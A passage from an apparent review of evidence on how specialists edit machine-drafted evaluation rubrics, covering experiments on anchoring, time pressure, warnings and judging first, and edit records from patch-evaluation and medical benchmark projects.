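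Imitation does not seem to have made the students' own messages less effective. In the assisted session, 12.9% of the messages they wrote themselves exposed a failure, compared with 4.4% in the unassisted session. But the students judged success themselves, and in the assisted session they could see the flagging tool's verdict as they did so. The tool flagged a failure in 89% of exchanges, so part of the increase may reflect the students applying a lower threshold for failure.

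Students treated suggestions and finished drafts differently. Twenty-one of the 71 used none of the suggested messages, and 17 mixed them with their own, but students submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports without edits. A drafted rubric is more like a drafted report because it stands unless someone changes it, so the gains from optional suggestions may not carry over.

### Teams that asked for ideas when they were stuck

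*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) reports workshops in which teams listed more risks with AI help. An impact assessment lists the possible benefits and harms of a product, ideally early in its design. Six teams assessed a companion chatbot, and four assessed a medical system for monitoring and allocating kidneys for transplant. Half of the teams in each set had an AI tool. The table gives the total number of ideas from the teams in each condition.

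| | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without AI | Kidney system, with AI | Kidney system, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Measures to reduce risks | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |

Assisted teams listed 20% more risks for the chatbot and about 10% more for the kidney system than unassisted teams did. Raters judged the assisted teams' chatbot risks more plausible, likely and severe, but not significantly more novel. Quality improved less for the kidney system, although raters considered the assisted teams' risks more specific to that product. With only three teams per condition for the chatbot and two for the kidney system, one unusually productive team could account for either increase in the number of risks.

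AI help does not seem to have displaced the teams' own ideas. Fewer than a quarter of the final ideas came directly from the AI. If that share holds for all 380 ideas the assisted teams listed, people wrote at least 285 of them, compared with 261 for the unassisted teams.

The tool's design may explain this. Participants in earlier trials had disliked a version that interrupted them with ideas, so Govers and colleagues changed it to offer short hints on request. It also accounted for what was already on the team's board, which reduced repetition. Teams mostly used it when they had run out of ideas or were running out of time. One participant said nobody in the team wanted to use it "until we'd come up with our own ideas first".

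These teams therefore started with a blank board and used AI to fill gaps, while a rubric editor starts with the machine's list and has to find what it missed. The researchers also noticed that the risks the AI suggested were mostly about what the model could or could not do, whereas people wrote more about long-term and societal effects. If the teams had started with the AI's suggestions, they might have paid less attention to those wider effects.

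### Feedback on rubrics that people wrote themselves

Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026), in *iRULER*, studied AI help with writing rubrics, but not with editing machine-drafted ones. They asked 36 people, mostly students, to write one rubric for social media advertisements and another for student speeches. Participants started each rubric from scratch and revised it with a model's feedback until they were satisfied.

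The three groups of 12 received different feedback. One got an overall score and a general comment. Another got separate scores for how well the criteria suited the task, how clearly the performance levels differed and how descriptive the wording was. The third used iRULER, which added explanations of those scores and could generate a complete revised rubric that participants could adopt.

The iRULER group's rubrics scored 86.3 out of 100, compared with 79.7 for the group with separate scores and 78.4 for the group with general comments. A model gave these scores using the same standards that had guided the feedback. The iRULER group had the most detailed information about what the model would reward, and could adopt a rubric the model had written. Two human experts checked the model's scoring of essays in a related experiment, but not its scoring of rubrics.

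The result also gives little information about coverage. The closest measure is the score for how well the criteria suited the task, and the groups did not differ significantly on that score or the other two. Every group had AI help, so Bai and colleagues could compare kinds of feedback but could not compare rubrics written with and without AI help.

One participant said they learned from an explanation that parts of their rubric overlapped, which they had not noticed. Such feedback could help specialists remove unnecessary criteria, whoever wrote the first draft. Another participant said the suggested revisions were so long that they had to read and then shorten them. A complete replacement rubric can therefore create some of the same work as a machine draft.

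### What model-written criteria tend to lack

A draft can mention a subject and still leave out what an expert would check. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) compared criteria from five dietitians, five maths teachers, ten lay people who had used such services, and five language models. All of them wrote criteria for answers to the same requests in nutrition or algebra, then revised those criteria after reading three model-written answers to each request.

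| Request | An expert's criterion | A model's criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Breakfast cereal | Less than 20% of the recommended daily value for added sugar, and at least 10% for fibre and for protein | A detailed assessment of the added sugar and its possible effects |
| Weight loss | No specific diets, such as ketogenic diets or intermittent fasting | Advice against harmful or unsustainable diets |
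| An algebra mistake | Tells the student that they divided when they should have subtracted | Appropriate notation and step-by-step calculations |

The models' criteria stayed close to the wording of the request. Experts added knowledge missing from the request, such as nutritional thresholds and alternative ways to solve an equation. They also thought about the person asking. Dietitians wanted answers to include questions about the person's dietary history and preferences, because technically correct advice might not suit that person. Lay people were more concerned with cost, layout and plain language.

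The model's cereal criterion shows why counting topics can overstate coverage. An answer that recommends a cereal with 35% of the daily value for added sugar and discusses the sugar at length could meet the model's criterion but would fail the dietitian's. The draft includes added sugar as a topic but lacks the requirement that distinguishes a good recommendation from a bad one.

An editor could easily miss this kind of defect, because a vague criterion makes the subject look covered. A specialist may read a line about sugar, agree with it and never ask whether it needs a limit, much as people in the fault-tree experiments underestimated what was missing. Choi and colleagues also found that the model's topics were broader than those of the unaided experts, who tailored theirs to the interviews.

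A specific criterion can still be wrong. One dietitian wanted an answer about Crohn's disease, a chronic bowel condition, to calculate fluid intake from body weight, at half an ounce per pound. Another dietitian might reject that rule, and a precise but mistaken criterion could penalise good answers more consistently than a vague one. Any details a specialist adds to a draft therefore need checking too.

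Szymanski and colleagues used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are well behind those available in late 2026, and gave them only brief instructions. A current model with a reference answer would probably write more specific criteria. The experts also did not edit the models' lists, so the comparison shows where a draft is likely to have gaps but not how often an expert would fill them. Records of criteria added in real projects are better evidence of this.

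Reading sample answers also affected the criteria. Experts often wrote knowledge-based criteria before they saw any answers. Afterwards, the criteria from all three sources became more alike, because each source responded to features of the answers. Experts, unlike the models, also added criteria in response to errors in the answers. Sample answers can therefore help a specialist notice a mistake worth penalising, but they may also draw attention away from something that every answer omits.

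### When a draft widens a list

For one specialist who keeps all the sound items in a draft, a simple formula gives the coverage of the edited list:

coverage = *d* + (1 − *d*) × *r*

Here *d* is the share of important items that the draft contains, and *r* is the share of the missing items that the specialist adds. In the code-review experiment, *d* was about 0.42 and final coverage was about 0.50, so *r* was roughly 0.14. The estimate of *r* is approximate because it combines an average with a median. Starting from the draft gave no better coverage than working from scratch.

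The value of *d* should count only criteria specific enough to be useful. Suppose a draft touches on 75% of what matters, but a fifth of its items are as vague as the cereal criterion. If the specialist leaves the draft unchanged, its useful coverage is only 60%, which is no improvement for someone who would have covered 60% alone.

A machine draft can reduce what two specialists cover together even when each covers as much as before. Suppose that each finds half of the important items from scratch and that what one misses is unrelated to what the other misses. Together they find 75%. If both instead start from a draft with 42% of the items, and each finds 14% of the rest, each still covers about 50%, but together they reach only about 57%. Real specialists tend to overlook the same difficult items, which would reduce the loss. The effect would still help to explain why code reviewers with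 ChatGPT's drafts discussed fewer different lines as a group than reviewers without them, although their individual reviews covered about as many.

A draft is therefore most likely to help a person who works alone, has little time or has run out of ideas, as many of the students and brainstorming teams had. It is more likely to narrow the list when several specialists would have contributed different knowledge without it, or when they mainly tidy a broad draft that already looks complete. A project that pays for two specialists per rubric could give the draft to only one and ask the other to list criteria from scratch. Comparing the two lists before merging them would reveal some of what the draft had missed.

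## Experiments on time pressure, incentives and the order of review

A project that shows specialists a draft can still change how they review it by allowing more time, paying for accuracy, warning them about bias, or asking for their own criteria before they open the draft. Researchers have tested each of these measures on simpler tasks, usually by varying one condition and counting how many of the machine's errors people accepted.

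Some experiments also measured how far people's answers moved towards the machine's. This measure matters more for point weights, which can end up anywhere between the draft's figure and the one the specialist would have chosen alone. For wrong criteria, the number of accepted errors is the better guide, because a specialist either keeps a criterion or removes it.

None of these experiments used rubrics, and only one involved open-ended lists.

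| Change to the review | Tried on specialists? | Tried on open-ended lists? | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| More time per item | Yes | No | 15 seconds per item in one experiment |
| Rejecting an item without having to correct it | No | No | A second person's time for the corrections |
| Bonus for accuracy | No | No | None |
| Warning about bias | Yes | Yes | About a minute to read |
| Own judgement before seeing the machine's | Not with the order varied | No | Up to the full time of writing from scratch |

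### More time when the machine is likely to be wrong

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked 47 crowdworkers to predict whether students would pass or fail a course, using facts such as absences and past failures. The workers practised on 15 students and learned the right answer each time. In the test they also saw a model's prediction, and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student. For eight of the 36 students, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction, so anyone who followed the model made a mistake.

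Workers accepted 52% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 33% when they had 25. The size of the benefit from the extra 15 seconds is uncertain, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 27 percentage points.

The model was also wrong about seven of the other 28 students, whose predictions had not been tampered with. Workers disagreed with only about a tenth of those 28 predictions, however much time they had. Extra time seems to have helped them catch mistakes they knew enough to recognise, but hardly helped with the mistakes the model made on its own. Collins finds so little disagreement hard to believe and suspects an error in the published chart.

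A second experiment, with 479 workers, tested whether to save the extra time for cases where the model was unsure. The researchers trained this model without three useful facts that the workers could see, such as hours of study. One group worked without the model and had 25 seconds per student. The other four groups saw its predictions and had an average of 17.5 seconds per student, but the researchers divided the time among students in different ways.

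| Group | Correct when the model was wrong and unsure | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|
| No model, 25 seconds | 61.8% | 61.9% |
| Same time for every student | 36.4% | 61.5% |
| 10 or 25 seconds at random | 36.2% | 61.1% |
| 25 seconds if the model was unsure, otherwise 10 | 37.5% | 61.0% |
| As above, with the model's confidence shown | 43.8% | 61.9% |

Giving workers more time made almost no difference on its own. They did better when they also saw a label showing that the model's confidence was low, but no group saw the label without the extra time, so the label alone may account for the whole improvement. Even with both, workers recovered only about a quarter of the accuracy they had lost by seeing the model's wrong predictions.

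Overall accuracy hardly changed. Collins points out that whenever workers followed fewer of the model's wrong predictions, they also followed fewer of its right ones. Workers given extra time without an explanation agreed less often even with the model's confident predictions (84%, versus 88% in the groups given equal or random time). Rastogi and colleagues suggest that these workers came to distrust the model because they spent longest on its weakest predictions.

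A drafting model could similarly mark low-confidence criteria so that specialists can spend longer on them. But the marks would not reveal missing criteria, and specialists who concentrate on the marked ones may have less time to look for them.

### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

The closest evidence on specialists comes from *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024). In this study, 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Everyone worked unaided first, then saw the same images two weeks later with a model's estimates. In each round, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown.

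The researchers counted an error as accepted when someone's first estimate was on the correct side of 25%, a threshold used in genetic testing, and their second followed the model to the wrong side. This happened in 38 of the 560 aided estimates, or 7%. The rate was the same with and without the countdown, at 19 of 280 estimates each.

The model also led people to correct 29 mistakes of the same kind, so on this measure it did slightly more harm than good. It still reduced the average error, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

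The 7% isn't comparable to the two-thirds of errors that primary care physicians missed when editing messages. The 560 estimates behind it include many where the model was right, or where the pathologist was wrong from the start and so had no correct judgement to abandon.

Time pressure may have made the accepted errors larger. These estimates were 27.8 points from the truth on average with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Each condition had only 19 of these estimates, and they varied widely, so the difference could be due to chance.

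The evidence that time pressure moved judgements further towards the model's figure is stronger. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same data to estimate the weight, from 0 to 1, that the pathologists gave the model's figure. The weight was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. A second measure of reliance rose by a similar amount, and that rise was statistically significant.

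This would be a small change in a rubric. If a specialist would have given a criterion 8 points and the draft gives it 3, a weight of 0.41 on the draft leads to about 6.0 points and a weight of 0.48 to about 5.6. Most of the shift toward the draft occurs even without time pressure.

Both weights probably overstate the model's influence, because no group made the second estimate unaided. Someone who looks at an image again may make a more accurate estimate, which would also be closer to that of a fairly accurate model, even if they ignored the model. The countdown could increase this overstatement, since it made the unaided first estimates less accurate and so less useful for predicting the second ones.

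More experienced participants relied on the model less, although only two of the 28 had under five years' experience. Participants who felt more confident while using the model relied on it more. A specialist's confidence in an edited rubric may therefore come partly from the draft.

Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier experiment in which time pressure made people rely on automation more and another in which it made them rely on it less. They also note that pathologists normally feel pressure from the number of cases waiting, which a countdown on each image may not reproduce. Specialists with a quota of rubrics can choose which steps to rush, and they might rush the search for missing criteria most, because nobody can see that they skipped it.

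### The effort of correcting an error

People may also let an error through because correcting it takes effort. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States. Each worker checked ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers told the workers that an AI had supplied the figures, but they had prepared them by hand to control the errors.

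They randomised three conditions:

- Half of the workers had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. The rest only had to mark it.
- Half could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they were among the most accurate 10%.
- The first three figures were either all right or all wrong.

The researchers then measured performance on the other seven figures, four of which contained an error.

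Requiring workers to enter a correction made them less willing to mark figures as wrong. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for workers who did not have to enter a correction, and this difference disappeared in a regression that accounted for the workers' characteristics.

They might not cancel out in a rubric. Leaving a sound criterion alone does no harm, but leaving a false one can distort every score. Extra effort could also discourage additions more than other edits, because deleting a criterion may take one click, whereas adding one means thinking of it, wording it and choosing its weight.

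Beck and colleagues suggest that one group of people could judge the suggestions and another could correct the rejected ones. For rubrics, a specialist could flag a gap in a few words, such as "nothing about emergencies", and leave the wording to someone else. This would take a second person's time, and the specialist should still check the result.

### Bonuses, first impressions and attitudes to AI

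The bonus had no meaningful effect. A worker with an average chance of winning could expect only 7.5 pence from it, but the workers may already have been trying hard, since they caught 82% of errors such as a mistyped digit and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for a valid figure, and a bonus could not teach them those rules.

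Paying participants for accuracy also did not reduce anchoring in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments. Neither result rules out an effect of payment on specialists, who might know enough to catch a difficult error if they had a reason to spend longer on it.

Starting with three wrong figures rather than three right ones also made no difference to how well workers checked the later figures. Project managers therefore can't count on a few obvious mistakes at the start to keep reviewers alert.

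Attitudes to AI mattered more. At least a week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had answered survey questions about AI and automation. Those with less favourable views caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they rejected more correct figures. The pattern remained after the researchers accounted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task.

The result gives a project a reason to include sceptics among its reviewers, but it doesn't show that making a reviewer more sceptical would improve their work, because attitudes were not randomised. Beck and colleagues warn that AI researchers, who probably view AI more favourably than most people, may miss errors when they evaluate automated systems.

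Workers who spent longer on the task also missed fewer errors and rejected more figures that were correct. This fits the results of Rastogi and colleagues, but the workers chose their own pace, so more careful workers may simply have taken longer. The experiment had no group working from scratch, so it can't show how many errors the suggestions caused.

### Warnings about anchoring

Warning reviewers is the easiest remedy to apply, and the only one that researchers have tried on open-ended lists. Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, adapted the topic-listing experiment by Choi and colleagues and added a warning. Six expert analysts listed the topics in 11 school improvement plans, in which principals set goals for their schools. Two analysts worked unaided, two received a list of eight topics from GPT-4o mini, and two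 received the same list with the warning. The fourth condition was the model alone.

In the warning, the researchers explained anchoring, said they had found evidence of it in earlier work, and asked the analysts to be "extra critical". Each pair then merged its topics into one list.

| | Unaided | Model's list | Model's list and warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics in the pair's list | 15 | 8 | 11 |
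| Topics that matched the model's | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Other topics | 11 | 5 | 4 |

The pair given the warning produced a longer list than the other aided pair, but contributed no more topics of their own. With two people in each condition, this is only weak evidence. It shows why list length is a poor measure of whether a warning works, since the analysts could lengthen their list by keeping more of the model's topics.

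All six analysts then agreed on 13 topics, five of which the model had missed, including attendance. They used these topics to label new plans under each of the three conditions in turn. Their labels agreed with the model's 54.6% of the time when they worked unaided and 73.4% of the time when they saw its suggestions. Adding the warning lowered agreement only to 71.4%.

Analysts also worked fastest with the warning, at 90 words a minute, compared with 71 with suggestions alone and 74 unaided. Practice may explain why they were faster despite being asked to take more care, since they always did the plans with the warning last.

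Akter and colleagues found no significant difference between the conditions in how often analysts used each topic. This is compatible with anchoring, because the model may have influenced which passages analysts assigned to a topic such as "attendance" without changing how often they used it.

Warnings worked better in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). In the first experiment, 175 university students diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether images contained more dark or more light cells. A simulated AI gave good advice on most images but was always wrong about one type, in which 40% of the cells were dark.

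Students who had read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong misdiagnosed 13% of the images for which the recommendation was wrong. Students who had read that 80% of the recommendations were correct misdiagnosed 20% of these images, and students who had read neither statement misdiagnosed 29%. Only the difference between the first and last groups was statistically significant, and only in the second half of the aided phase. The warning did not noticeably affect performance on the other images, so the students had not become suspicious of every recommendation.

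A general warning about errors and bias also helped in a second experiment. But in a third, people who had both the AI and a warning still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

The tasks may explain why the warning helped the students more than the analysts. A student who doubts a diagnosis can check it by looking at the cells again, but an analyst who doubts that a list is complete has to reread the plans without knowing what to look for. A warning may therefore help specialists catch wrong criteria, especially ones that are easy to check, more than it helps them think of missing ones.

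### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Reviewers can also form their own view before they see the machine's. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 laypeople in Spain to read witness statements and judge whether a defendant's probability of guilt was high, medium or low. A supposed AI system gave the right assessment in the first two cases and the wrong one in the third. One group gave their judgement before seeing the system's assessment, and the other gave theirs after.

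In the third case, 66% of those who judged first were right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the wrong assessment. Seeing a wrong assessment can therefore make people less accurate, but this result doesn't show that judging first protects them once they see it.

When the people who had judged first then saw the assessment and could confirm or change it, only 43% gave the right answer, compared with 34% of the other group at the same step. The difference was not statistically significant. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had a similar result. With the AI's assessment in front of them, 31% of those who had judged first were right in all three cases where it was wrong, compared with 30% of the others.

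Few people adopted the AI's wrong answer. In the first experiment, 10 of the 74 people who had judged first finally agreed with the AI, 32 gave the right answer, and 32 chose "medium", although some of that last group may have chosen it from the start. Counting only the people who accepted the AI's error would have missed 32 of the 42 wrong answers.

Other experiments have found a benefit from making a judgement before seeing the machine's. Agudo and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and colleagues in which people had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. When the AI's advice was wrong, people who answered before seeing it performed better and followed it less often than those who saw it first, though they still sometimes followed it. In an experiment by Green and Chen, people predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. They were most accurate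 when they made one prediction before seeing the algorithm's and another afterwards.

Writing criteria before seeing the machine's draft may protect a rubric better than answering first protected the verdicts in Agudo and colleagues' experiment. Their participants had to replace one answer with another, whereas a specialist can keep their own criteria and add the draft's. For example, an emergency warning that the specialist has already written stays in the rubric unless someone deletes it. Weights would be less protected, because the specialist still has to settle on one number after seeing two.

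As with the medical students who wrote their own notes first, no experiment has tested whether the order makes the difference.

### The cost of independent work

Dietz, in *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, argues that people should not simply check and correct a model's scores, because they may trust its labels and approve them uncritically. Dietz calls this the "Rubber-Stamp Effect". If developers then use the reviewed scores as examples to improve the model, they feed its errors back into it. The same could happen if a project used edited rubrics to teach a model to write drafts.

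In the first experiment by Agudo and colleagues, only 25 of the 150 people accepted the machine's wrong assessment. Dietz therefore overstates their result by citing it as evidence that showing the machine's answer first usually leads to blind agreement. The stronger finding is that seeing the assessment made people less accurate even when they did not accept it.

Dietz considers independent grading safer, because experts who score answers before seeing the model's scores can't anchor to them. But it is slow, and the experts have no support. They find it hard to reduce a long answer to one number, they interpret the same instructions differently, and they overlook things. Dietz also cites Shankar and colleagues, who found that people refine their criteria as they grade, and that some criteria depend on the answers they see. Even a specialist who writes criteria without seeing a machine draft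 may therefore need to revise them after reading some answers.

Dietz proposes instead that experts decide which pieces of information matter for each request, while a model searches the answers for that information. For a rubric, the specialist would write the criteria and the model would only grade. This keeps the specialist's judgement independent, but it gives up the time that a draft was supposed to save. Dietz does not report an experiment comparing this arrangement with the others.

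At the 17.7 minutes per rubric that Shah and colleagues recorded, specialists would need 295 hours to write full rubrics for 1,000 questions before opening any drafts. Doing this for a random tenth of the questions would take about 30 hours and would show what the drafts tend to omit, but it would not fix the other 900 rubrics. Specialists could instead spend two minutes on each of the 1,000 questions, noting the main points before they open the draft, which would take about 33 hours. That might catch the most serious omissions in every rubric, but none of these experiments tested whether such a short list is enough.

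## Edit records from projects that built rubrics from machine drafts

Several projects have published records of what specialists changed in machine-drafted rubrics. These records are closer to the actual work of editing rubrics than experiments with labels or topic lists are. But nobody planted known defects in the drafts, so the records are better evidence of what specialists changed than of what they missed.

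### How each project made its drafts

The most detailed test comes from Google. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied patches, which are code changes meant to fix a bug. A patch written by a model can pass the available tests without properly fixing the bug, so they wanted to give an automated judge a rubric for each bug. A model drafted 50 rubrics from the bug reports and the correct fixes. One engineer edited each draft and wrote down the reasons, and a second checked the edits.

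For CLR-voyance, Nagar and colleagues gave the drafting model a patient's whole hospital record, including what happened after the decision in question. Two orthopaedic surgeons reviewed rubrics for spine cases, and two family physicians reviewed those for cases involving obesity.

For JHealthBench-L, Hisada and colleagues had a model draft rubrics by adapting physicians' existing HealthBench rubrics to Japan. They instructed it not to add, delete, merge or split criteria or change their point values. In *ScholarEval* (Moussa, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025), a model extracted criteria for judging 117 research ideas from peer reviews of the original papers, and six experts corrected the criteria.

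All four drafting models therefore had material beyond the question itself, and their drafts probably had fewer gaps than they would have had without it.

### More deletions than additions

Google's engineers changed 44 of the 50 drafts (88%). Shi and colleagues measured the changes by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the draft into the final version. The median edit distance was 276 characters, and the median as a share of the draft's length was 14%. The most heavily edited draft changed by 70%, and none needed a complete rewrite.

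The engineers deleted material from 39 rubrics, reworded parts of 14 and added to three. In 31 rubrics they removed unnecessary requirements, such as a demand for extra tests. Ten drafts followed the known fix too closely and would have rejected other valid fixes. Nine contained factual errors, such as a wrong diagnosis of the bug. The other edits clarified the scope of the fix or made the wording consistent.

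The engineers may have gone too far in deleting requirements such as "changes must be minimal", which they considered too general. When three people later used the edited rubrics to judge 115 patches, they disagreed about 34, and nine of those disagreements concerned unnecessary changes. A separate list shows 25 patches on which the automated judge differed from the people's final verdict, nine of them for the same reason. Shi and colleagues now propose a universal rule that rejects patches with unnecessary changes. They do not trace the disagreements to particular deletions, but a clearer version of the deleted requirement might have prevented some disagreements.

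Physicians also rejected more than they added. Those working on CLR-voyance could not delete a drafted criterion but could mark it unsuitable. They did so about 270 times in nearly 2,500 reviews of individual criteria, and they reworded 38 criteria and added 30. The finished JHealthBench-L lacks 18 of the original criteria and has 10 new ones.

Wordy drafts explain part of this pattern. Hisada and colleagues found that when the model changed a criterion's content, its version was typically 15% longer than a plain translation. The model tended to elaborate on conditions, leaving physicians to cut the extra wording.

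Shi and colleagues conclude from the deletions that their drafts were too wordy rather than incomplete. The edits do show wordiness, but they are much weaker evidence of completeness, because a missing requirement appears in the record only if someone thinks of it.

### One surgeon's thirty additions

One surgeon made all 30 additions to the CLR-voyance rubrics and reworded 33 criteria. The other surgeon reworded five and added none. The two family physicians reworded and added none, although they marked 6% of the criteria unsuitable.

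The first surgeon added criteria in 17 of 52 cases. At that rate, the second would have added some in about 17 of 51. The two might have reviewed different cases, which would make the comparison less fair. Nagar and colleagues report how well the members of each pair agreed when grading answers, so each pair must have shared some cases, but they do not say how many. In a later task comparing models' answers, only one surgeon rated most of the spine comparisons.

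Differences between the cases are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because many of the additions should matter in a wide range of spine cases. Eight called for a clinical examination as the first step, and seven concerned care after surgery, such as preventing blood clots. The second surgeon may have considered the drafts adequate without these points or may not have noticed that they were missing.

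The model's answer already satisfied 25 of the 30 additions. The interface hid the answer when the physicians first edited the rubric, but they could return to the rubric after reading the answer. The surgeon may therefore have taken some additions from good points in the answer. Those additions would still fill real gaps, but taking additions from the answer would not reveal a requirement missing from both the draft and the answer.

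Nagar and colleagues attribute the difference between the pairs to specialty. In their view, the family physicians treated the draft as a screening list and expressed their judgement when grading answers. One family physician wrote most of the study's 387 comments explaining grades, so adding nothing to the draft need not mean inattention. But the study had only two physicians per specialty, and one surgeon also added nothing, so personal habit explains the pattern equally well.

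The interface may have contributed too. Physicians had to mark every drafted criterion as suitable or unsuitable before they could continue, but adding a criterion was optional and meant using a button at the bottom of the list. They had written instructions to supply missing criteria, but could finish a case without looking for any.

### Whether editing improved the grading

Shi and colleagues also tested whether the edits made the automated judge more accurate. Three people labelled each of the 115 patches valid or invalid and settled disagreements by discussion. The judge then labelled the same patches, once with the draft rubrics and once with the edited ones.

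They compared the labels using Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

kappa = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of patches on which the judge and the people agreed, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance, given how often each chose "valid". With the edited rubrics, they agreed on 78% of the patches. The people called 38% of them valid and the judge called 55% valid, so they would have agreed by chance on 0.38 × 0.55 + 0.62 × 0.45, or about 49%. Kappa is (0.78 − 0.49) ÷ (1 − 0.49), or about 0.57.

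The patch counts for the draft rubrics in this table are worked out from the published rates.

| Judge's result | Draft rubrics | Edited rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Valid patches accepted, out of 44 | 29 | 41 |
| Invalid patches accepted, out of 71 | 19 | 22 |
| Agreement with people | 70% | 78% |
| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.57 |

Editing made the judge more lenient, as expected when most edits are deletions. It accepted 12 more valid patches and three more invalid ones, which raised the share of accepted patches that were valid from 60% to 65%. Shi and colleagues cite that rise as evidence that the edits also helped the judge avoid invalid patches, but it came entirely from the additional valid patches.

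Making a draft more lenient helps when it is too strict. A draft that omits a requirement is already too lenient on that point, and deleting other lines would not fix it.

The test also cannot detect requirements missing from the edited rubrics, because the people who labelled the patches used the same rubrics as the judge. Suppose a rubric does not require a fix to work when two parts of a program run at once. The labellers and the judge could both accept a patch that fails then, and the test would count their shared mistake as agreement, so kappa could reach 1 even if every rubric had the same gap.

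The edited rubrics also had an advantage over the drafts because people used them to create the standard, so the judge and the people worked from the same text only in the edited-rubric condition. An earlier part of the study suggests that verdicts depend on which rubric is used. Three engineers each judged 52 patches twice, first with their own rubric and then with a colleague's, and each engineer's two sets of verdicts agreed at a kappa of only 0.35 to 0.49. The drafts may therefore have scored lower partly because they differed from the edited rubrics, rather than because they were worse.

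A fairer test would use labels from engineers who had seen neither version. The published result is still good evidence that the edits brought the judge closer to what the engineers wanted, especially since ten drafts would have rejected valid fixes. The unedited drafts added little, as the judge reached about the same kappa with them as it did with only the correct fix and no rubric (0.39).

### The cost of writing rubrics separately

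The same three engineers had written their own rubrics from scratch for the five bugs behind those 52 patches. When each engineer applied their own rubrics, agreement was poor, at 0.31 on Fleiss's kappa, a version of the measure for more than two people. They disagreed about the causes of the bugs, unnecessary changes and requirements beyond correct function, and they sometimes misunderstood the code.

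Agreement was much higher between pairs of engineers who used the same rubric, ranging from 0.53 to 0.84. The three engineers then discussed their differences, designed a template and wrote shared rubrics. When three people new to the study used these rubrics, their agreement was 0.66.

A project that avoids machine drafts to keep its specialists independent may get rubrics that depend heavily on who wrote them. One engineer's rubric could pass a patch that another's would fail. A shared draft reduces this problem, but specialists who work from the same draft can agree on criteria that are wrong.

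The three engineers also benefited from working separately, because comparing their rubrics showed them what their template should specify. If they had all started from one draft, some of their differences might never have come up.

The original HealthBench rubrics have similar problems, although physicians wrote them. Hisada and colleagues found contradictions where a rubric combined several physicians' work. In a case about postpartum depression, an answer that suggested splitting or skipping antidepressant doses could earn 7 points under one criterion and lose 10 under another. Under a different rubric, an answer lost 8 points for telling someone to follow the emergency dispatcher's instructions. One criterion read, in full, "Uses heavily technical terms like."

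The model carried these faults into its drafts because its instructions allowed it to flag them but not to restructure the rubric. So specialists who edited the drafts had to watch for earlier physicians' mistakes as well as the model's.

### What later reviewers found

Each JHealthBench-L rubric went through two rounds of review. In the first, a specialist compared the model's proposal with the original and a plain translation.

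| First specialist's choice | Criteria | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted the model's proposal | 831 | 80.7% |
| Used the plain translation | 149 | 14.5% |
| Rewrote the criterion | 45 | 4.4% |
| Deleted the criterion | 5 | 0.5% |

The specialists also added one criterion. In 140 cases the model's proposal and the plain translation were identical, but excluding them lowers the adoption rate only to 79%.

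Two physicians then reviewed each rubric without seeing where its criteria came from, and both approved 93.6% of the criteria. At least one reviewer asked for changes to 5.0% of the adopted proposals, 6.7% of the specialists' rewrites and 14.1% of the plain translations. With only 45 rewrites, the difference between the first two rates could be due to chance, but the reviewers did not find the model's wording worse than the specialists' own.

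The approval rate is less reassuring because the two reviewers rarely questioned the same criteria. Between them they flagged 65 criteria, but the published counts imply that both flagged only about one of these. Chance would produce about the same overlap, since each reviewer flagged roughly 3% of the criteria. Kappa was therefore near zero, even though the reviewers made the same decision on 93.7% of the criteria.

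Hisada and colleagues point out that kappa is unreliable when reviewers approve almost everything, and they treat the high approval rate as confirmation that the first round went well. But if most of the flagged faults were real, each reviewer missed nearly everything the other found, and a third reviewer would probably have found more. Some flags may have been matters of taste. Reviewers also had little time, with 15 minutes budgeted to check about 13 criteria and grade a model's answer against them.

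The later reviews produced most of the additions. The first specialists added one criterion and deleted five, but the finished set has 10 additions and 18 deletions. The other nine additions and 13 deletions must have come from the second round or from the final decisions by the research group, which included physicians. Some additions may have come from splitting one criterion into two, which reviewers often requested. Even so, others clearly wanted to add to lists that a specialist had already approved.

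Five of the problems that the later reviewers caught were criteria that only looked localised, and the first specialists had missed all five. In one, the model had inserted the name of a Japanese institution, but the service described does not exist in Japan. In another, it had left the foreign organisation beside the Japanese one. A third still followed a foreign convention for classifying drugs. A Japanese name is easy to spot, and a busy reader who sees one may assume that someone has already adapted the rest of the criterion.

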